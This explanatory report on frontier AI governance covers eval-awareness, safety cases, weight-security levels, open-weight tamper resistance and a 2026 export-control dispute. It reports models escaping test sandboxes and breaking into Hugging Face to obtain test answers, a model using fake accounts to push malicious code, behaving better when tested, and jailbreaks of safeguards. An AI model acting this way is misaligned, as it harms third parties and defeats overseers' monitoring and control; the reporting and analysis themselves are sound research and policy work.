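In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and turn on their full pollution controls only during those tests. Investigators could look for the code that did this because Volkswagen's engineers had written it. A language model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, in which case investigators would have no such code to look for.

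Whether this distorts the results, and in which direction, is less obvious than the Volkswagen case suggests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations with real users. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

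These tests made the models look less safe than they were, which is the less dangerous error. But a model that correctly guessed a test's purpose could also look safer than it is. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute repeated the scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The models would behave the same way in the test under either explanation, so a pass alone doesn't show which is right.

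Some evidence doesn't depend on tests. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it warned that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployments, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. However, a record of real use isn't available on the day a model is released.

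### Drugs, aircraft and locksmiths

Legislators don't usually wait for full understanding before they act. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully know how they work. Regulators approve a drug when trials show that it helps more than it harms, and they keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards. The law also licenses locksmiths without knowing for certain what they intend to do. On this view, it is unreasonable to expect AI developers to provide a certainty that no other industry provides.

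The reply is right about accidents, where an ordinary user gets a dangerous answer by chance. A developer can run the equivalent of a drug trial, report the failure rate with its 3/*n* bound, and monitor the model after release. A regulator could then decide whether the rate is tolerable, as it does for drug side effects.

Test results are much weaker evidence about attacks than about a drug's safety, because an attacker can look for whatever the testers missed. Backup systems also give less assurance against attacks than against accidents. Aircraft designers aim to make catastrophic system failures rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. They can't test for that directly, since it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, so they reason from the parts. If three independent backups each fail once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion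 hours. An AI developer also has layers, such as refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring, but a thoughtful attacker works on all of them together, so the developer can't assume that they will fail independently. Airport security is a closer comparison, because it also faces attackers, and nobody promises that it will stop every weapon.

A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will usually work on every copy, whereas a con artist who talks one locksmith into opening a stranger's door has to start again with the next, who may call the police. A model without access to earlier conversations also has no record of the previous fifty attempts.

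So the comparison with other industries supports regulating AI even without a guarantee of what a model will refuse, but it doesn't justify treating a good test score as a safety record.

### Arguing from incomplete evidence

Companies that can't prove their products are safe often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required one from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The main claim rests on narrower claims, each with its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which part of the argument is weakest.

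In a safety case for refusals, a developer might claim that its model won't substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer could support this by arguing that a jailbreak takes an expert many hours, that it monitors accounts and would close this one before the jailbreak succeeded, and that nobody can steal the weights and remove the safeguards. The case can be persuasive even if each of these claims is uncertain, as long as they don't all depend on the same assumption.

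Anthropic has published arguments of this type about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. This risk differs from misuse by a user, but the reasoning faces the same gaps in the evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model's unauthorised actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low".

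The misalignment section of the August report builds on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The third is that a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four weaker arguments support the third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their alignment. Four separate arguments are much stronger than one, but if the models can recognise tests, the alignment tests are weaker evidence. The experience with earlier models may be weaker evidence too, since it came partly from tests. Anthropic lists this problem among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

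In October 2026, the research group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

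This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither, and its comments led only to small changes. The reviewers' agreement is therefore some evidence, though a developer can't apply it to the next model. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the argument for safety gets weaker as capabilities improve, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy show how fast one kind of ability can improve.

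A safety case can also fail simply because a safeguard it relies on isn't working. A security practitioner's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and that it revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological threats for the worse. The gap directly affected the withholding of dangerous information, and checking the classifiers was enough to expose it.

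METR's reviews of a different section, on the risk that AI will automate research and development, show that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is poor. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative from the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),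 saying it could help competitors, so the public has to trust METR for much of the argument.

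## What does it take to secure a model, and what if its weights are public?

Almost every safeguard on a model's answers depends on the developer controlling the model. Someone who steals the weights can run them on their own machines without classifiers or account monitoring, and can train the refusals away for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain its classifier, but it can't remove stolen weights from the thief's machines.

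### Who would steal the weights?

A criminal group that stole a model's weights could sell them or demand a ransom. A rival developer could use them to save hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs. An intelligence service could give its hackers a model that refuses no requests, and would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Any of them might bribe, blackmail or persuade an employee to help steal the weights.

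The machines that answer customers need a copy of the weights, so the developer can't lock the file away. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes also stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably end this practice.

The size of a model's weight file helps the defender because a large file takes longer to steal. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A thief who can send out 100 megabits a second needs about 44 hours to copy it. If the developer caps the outgoing traffic of the machine that holds the file at 1 megabit a second, the same copy takes about six months, which gives the security team far longer to notice. The cap has little effect on customers, since a written answer is only a few kilobytes. It does not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a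 disk.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether a model is secure depends on who is attacking it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, therefore defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers a system at each level can probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the effort | Budget for one operation |
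|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, for a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

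The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also keep out the attackers in the rows above. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one. A developer can use those estimates to see which attacks it still has to block to reach the next level.

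SL5 is meant to stop attackers with a thousand times the budget of those at SL3. They are also a different kind of attacker, since a state can tap communication lines, plant employees and protect its hackers from prosecution. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into a usable standard, describes attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art". It argues that AI data centres need their own standard, one that can be updated and that lets researchers keep working productively. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, researchers who wrote the RAND levels propose a national "sprint" to reach SL5, and they don't expect companies to get there alone.

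Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, spies could still steal the methods and know-how that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines this problem. Unlike weights, these insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a spy can pick some of them up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A cap on outgoing traffic won't protect them, since an important idea may fit in one sentence. The report lists 44 ways to attack these insights and proposes five parallel security levels.

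### How the laws word the duty

The March 2025 draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for providers to meet at least the SL3 goal on RAND's scale, or an equivalent, and to aim higher where the risk warranted it. The final version of July 2025 has no such minimum. Each provider instead defines its own security goal, which must cover at least insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects.

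These are roughly the attackers in the SL3 row, but SL3 also specifies how capable they are. A provider could satisfy the final wording with a goal of stopping a lone hacker who has a month to work, and the AI Office would have to argue that this was too modest. The advantage of the final wording is that providers can change their goals as attackers change, without waiting for a revision of the Code.

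The Code gives more detail on methods, listing measures such as encrypting stored weights, running background checks on staff who can access them, and hiring outsiders to test the defences. Providers may substitute other measures that achieve the same result.

California and Illinois ask for less. In both states, a large developer's framework must describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Neither names an attacker or a level, so a developer that honestly wrote that it defends against amateurs would have met this part of the law. (It would also have told every criminal group where to look.)

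The word "modification" covers a saboteur who alters the weights without taking them, for example so that the model inserts flaws into the code it writes. An intruder who runs the model on the developer's own servers neither modifies nor transfers the weights, so a framework could leave that case out. The duty also doesn't cover trade secrets about how to train a model, because they aren't weights. And it applies only to frontier models, which excludes the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if thieves would want them.

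### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of this assumes that the threat is a person. In July 2026 the intruder was a model that OpenAI was testing.

According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their refusals and turned off the classifiers it uses with customers. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, worked in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for installing software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes this to the models being "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

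OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident on 5 July, a day after the internal service became unstable, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion independently and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days after the disclosure. By then, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

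The models had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Helen Toner, who heads the research centre CSET, urged the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a fuller report on 26 August, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published their own.

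Nobody stole any weights, so even an SL5 system designed only to keep people from copying them might have allowed this attack. The rules on weights in California and Illinois don't cover it either. The Code and another part of the Illinois law come closer. The Code's measures against insiders also cover models that try to copy themselves out or commit sabotage. The Illinois law, in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" while the company uses it internally. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. But the law requires this only for catastrophic risk, and a break-in at one technology company falls well short of its definition.

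### What OpenAI now requires of itself

OpenAI changed its rules in stages, and the order matters because a second escape came between them.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its research systems and wider monitoring. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company had also paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

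On 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If this was the kind of alarm described in August, staff missed their own deadline by a wide margin. Stan (2026) reported the delay in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, while American lawmakers were pressing for compulsory "kill switches". OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

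OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, contains the rules now in force. They divide a model's life into three stages, with a safety review each time before a model moves to the next.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems, for training and tests | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Outside those systems, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own training to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
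| Public release | With customers | The same training, classifiers, and investigation of suspicious users afterwards |

Containment matters most at the research stage because OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. If a model does reach the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the job automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Frontier research models also stop producing output if the switch fails.

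Several of these promises are precise enough to write into law. An inspector could order a halt and time it, or try to reach the internet from a training machine. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the job, and in September reaching that decision took most of the time. The automatic pause is therefore probably the more important change. It depends on the monitor recognising an escape, and the monitor relies on trained models, which have the weaknesses of all classifiers.

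EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach. It also reports that the company delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they didn't yet meet its safety standards.

So far these are mostly promises. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, but a document outside the framework doesn't bind the developer in the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers internal use, but only "in some cases". OpenAI has asked for more binding rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats a full safety case as an aspiration.

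The 20% estimate suggests one reason a developer might want such a law. Without it, a company that monitors everything has a cost that a careless rival avoids.

### Is a duty to secure easier to write than a duty to withhold?

Securing a model's weights is in several ways easier than controlling what the model tells users. Hardly anyone outside the company has a good reason to copy the weights, so a security rule doesn't have to distinguish hired testers from thieves. The people it wrongly blocks are usually the developer's own staff, who may lose an afternoon waiting for permission to open a file, rather than students or hospitals. Banks and hospitals already encrypt data, log who opens it and require two people to approve sensitive changes. Auditors know how to check for all of these measures, but they have no comparable tradition of checking what a chatbot refuses to say.

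The hard part is deciding when the controls are good enough. Many companies have been hacked after passing an audit. A regulator can't rely on counting thefts either, because the best spies leave no trace, and a developer that has never found an intruder may be very secure or may not be looking. Nor can it calculate the risk from a run of clean tests, because attackers look for whatever the testers missed, as they do with jailbreaks.

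States are the hardest attackers to stop. A law requiring SL5 today would demand a level of security that even the people who defined it think needs a national effort. For example, a company can check a new employee's references, but it can't consult an intelligence service's files on foreign agents. Requiring SL3 would be demanding but familiar, though a determined state might still succeed. The March 2025 draft of the Code took roughly this approach, and a government could add to it by sharing warnings and vetting key staff.

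Cheaper attacks complicate even the lower levels, because RAND's budgets describe what human teams could do in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network had a median cost of $168, so the $10,000 budget in the SL2 row would now pay for about 60 of them. That network had no defenders watching it and the model's safeguards were off, so the comparison overstates what an attacker could do. Still, a thief with an SL2 budget may soon have skills that RAND assigned to a criminal syndicate. A law that referred to "SL2" would need to specify whether the term refers to the attacker's budget or skill.

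The number of developers that need protection is also growing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of these models will probably belong to companies without a large security department.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to spread the duty more widely by requiring developers, the services that host models, the businesses that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. A good argument for this is that an escaped agent does less damage when its target is well defended. The proposal would also shift some of the responsibility for an incident like July's onto the victim, which would benefit a company in OpenAI's position.

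### Once the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get what a thief would otherwise have to steal. The developer may have excellent reasons for publishing, but the safeguards fail as they would after a theft. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, and a company building a homework helper will probably use it, but because the classifier is a separate program, someone who wants dangerous help will leave it out. The developer also has no account to suspend and no record of requests to review.

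Once a model's weights are public, any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. One approach is *tamper-resistant training*, which tries to make refusals survive later retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model, then adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. The safeguards survived most of the attacks the researchers tried. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues reran tests of this method and another, making small changes to the tests. Sometimes changing only the random choices made during retraining defeated a defence that had looked durable, which is a serious weakness because an attacker can retrain the model as often as he likes and needs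 to succeed only once.

Removing dangerous documents before training has held up better. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the filtered models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so that much retraining takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations for a model of 6.9 billion weights. An attacker with a single chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would finish in about three and a half hours, or two weeks for a model a hundred times larger.

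The need for computing power would stop very few people. Finding the right documents is harder and may well stop an amateur, but not a state laboratory that already has them. Data filtering therefore gives an open model limited protection, mostly in biology.

### How far behind are open models?

The damage that an open model can add depends on how it compares with the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tests in 2025, which can mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 6 months behind handles tasks about 40% as long as the leader's, and a model 10 months behind handles tasks about 23% as long. But the gap also means that a closed developer's safeguards provide only a short delay before an open model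 has similar abilities. If the 2025 gap still applied, an open model could match the Zero Energy results of December 2026 between June and October 2027.

That estimate assumes that open developers keep pace and keep publishing their best models, and neither is certain. But a legislator who requires strict safeguards on closed models should probably expect the benefit to last only months.

### Should release depend on tests?

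People who want release to depend on tested risk point out that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can withdraw it the same day, but it can't recall the copies of an open model. Wrongly withholding the weights delays their release by some months, and the developer can end that delay whenever the evidence improves.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it retrained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained models still fell short of OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, and it published the weights. This kind of test is more relevant to open-weight models than an ordinary refusal test, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguard that a refusal test measures.

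Supporters of openness reply that defenders need these models too, and the Hugging Face incident is a good example. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to fight the intrusion. Someone investigating an attack has to show the model the attacker's code and ask what it does, and a closed model's classifiers may block that request. An open model also lets the victim avoid sharing its secrets. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company makes its money from open models, but the example is still relevant.

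Verified access is the obvious alternative, but OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme only after the attack. Defenders could join such programmes in advance, but many small organisations won't think of it until they need help, and a company in another country may not qualify.

The case for openness also rests on research and competition. Outside scientists can't study a model's activations through a chat window, and much of the work on tamper resistance depends on public weights. A start-up that builds on an open model doesn't depend on a supplier that may raise its prices or switch the model off. A strict rule in one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to publish weights, as Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model illustrates. The rule would then hinder domestic researchers and firms much more than attackers.

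Each argument is sound for some models. If a model adds little to what anyone can already download, openness has real benefits and a ban would protect nobody. The fact that a release can't be undone matters more when a model is clearly ahead of everything public, especially in biology, where defenders can't issue a patch. People mostly disagree about which case a particular model fits, and the best available evidence is a test of the retrained model.

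### What could a developer still withhold?

An open-weight developer can't promise what its model will refuse after release, but it controls what it publishes, so a duty to withhold has to apply before the weights are public. Such a duty could build on existing Illinois law, which defines "deploy" as making a model available "for use, modification, copying" or combination with other software. That definition includes publishing the weights. A large developer's framework must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy.

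A stricter law could require that review to include a test of the model with its refusals trained away, and make the developer hold back the weights if the result crosses a limit. The law would have to set how much retraining the testers must attempt, since any model becomes dangerous with enough of it. It might set the amount at, for example, 1% of the computing power used in the original training, because an attacker with much more could train his own model. A developer whose model failed could filter its data and train again, or offer the model as a hosted service until public models had caught up.

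After a model's weights are released, only people other than the developer can intervene. OpenAI's proposed duty on hosting services would cover companies that rent out access to an open model, which can run a classifier and close accounts just as the original developer could. This would cover many users, since few people own machines that can run a very large model, but it would not cover those who do, including well-funded criminal groups and states.

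## What happened when the US government acted on a bypassed safeguard?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic took them offline worldwide that night. Officials had heard that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. No American law specified how serious a bypass had to be before the government could step in, so the department used export controls. It had never used them to restrict access to an AI model.

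### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos, another version of the model, only to a few vetted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable that week, found the bypass and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies contacted officials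 that evening or the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a malicious false alarm seems unlikely.

The rest happened on Friday 12 June (times are Eastern):

- *1 p.m.* The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to withdraw both models because of a "national security threat". A source at the company says that the caller gave no further details.
- *5:21 p.m.* A letter arrives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needs a licence before it gives any foreign national access, and faces criminal and civil penalties if it disobeys.
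- *About 10 p.m.* Users lose access.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

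### What had the researchers found?

Officials described the bypass as grave. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A US official later said the government had also run its own tests. Another official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos.

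Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, said the technique had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. On 30 June, Anthropic published fuller results, in which three less capable models (its own Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found every flaw that Amazon had reported Fable finding. The company also acknowledged, as its first statement had not, that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. At least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

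Outsiders could check very little of this, because Amazon kept its report private and the government didn't publish its tests. The best independent evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had served on the US expert group that renegotiated the export controls on "intrusion software". Anthropic asked her to read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers then got similar help indirectly, and needed several manual steps to turn it into test scripts. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work that should never have led to an export control.

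Moussouris's account supports Anthropic's, though Anthropic chose her as a reader. More than 80 security executives also signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. The letter is some evidence that other models could already do this kind of work, since the signatories could judge that from their own jobs. But Moussouris says her colleagues signed without having read the report, so the letter is no evidence about what Amazon found.

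Anthropic and US officials may partly have been arguing about different things. Anthropic was describing what the bypass had actually extracted. Officials seem to have been thinking about what else the same safeguards protected, since Anthropic itself had said that a model of this class was too dangerous for general release. A bypass that has extracted only a little is still worrying if it could extract more. But Anthropic had given Fable a wide safety margin for this situation, and nobody has published evidence that Amazon's technique got past it.

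Amazon's bypass also wasn't the first, since Anthropic had disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had found one. The public therefore already knew that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, and Amazon's discovery added one more technique.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks said Amodei had declined to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Another official told Politico that "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

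People close to Anthropic deny most of this. They say that the first call included a demand to withdraw the model but no technical details, that senior staff were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. But its officials did argue to the government that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same.

No recording or transcript is public, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The accounts do agree that Anthropic didn't withdraw Fable when officials first asked. Whether that was reckless depends on how dangerous the bypass was and what the callers told the company about it.

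### Several reasons, several remedies

The administration gave three reasons for the order, and each implied a different condition for lifting it. Sacks said the government would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. But an official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own systems were better protected, perhaps in a few weeks, which Anthropic couldn't bring about by changing its classifiers. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter didn't mention the bypass and instead cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

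Anthropic and the government already had grievances with each other. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models unless autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance were excluded, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Herrera and Nolan also relay Washington Post reporting on Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had shared with selected organisations. According to that reporting, the government approved a list of 111 recipients, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it promptly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

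This history helps explain why the order included Mythos 5. Concern about who the vetted partners were would be a reason to take Mythos away from them, but a weakness in Fable's safeguards would not, since the partners were supposed to have Mythos's cyber abilities anyway. So Amazon's report probably triggered the order without being its only cause.

### How can a prompt be an export?

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer at its Seattle office, the law treats this as an export to Canada unless she is a permanent resident of the United States. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*, and it is how the June order applied to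 people inside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The department normally publishes lists of what needs a licence. It can act faster by sending an *"is informed" letter*, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that it sent them to Nvidia, the chip designer, about sales to China in 2025. Although these letters usually concern dealings with specific customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, Anthropic's covered every foreign national in the world.

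Lawyers doubted above all that a customer who uses a model over the internet receives an export, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which industry has relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. (Legislatures do sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that already exists.)

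The government could reply in two ways. It could argue that access amounts to a transfer because a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports. The government could instead argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that a single answer might count as controlled "technology" if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This is a more promising legal argument, but it would justify controlling only those answers. The letter named the models themselves and didn't say which controlled items they would help anyone build.

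The order was also much broader than the regulation it cited. That regulation concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered civilians in countries such as Denmark. Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible" the day before Bloomberg published the letter, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

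Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted but left the legal question open.

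On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether it had followed the public notice process that the act requires for new controls on emerging technology, and what would persuade it to lift the order. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

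### The settlement

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) told it that the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made more fixes.

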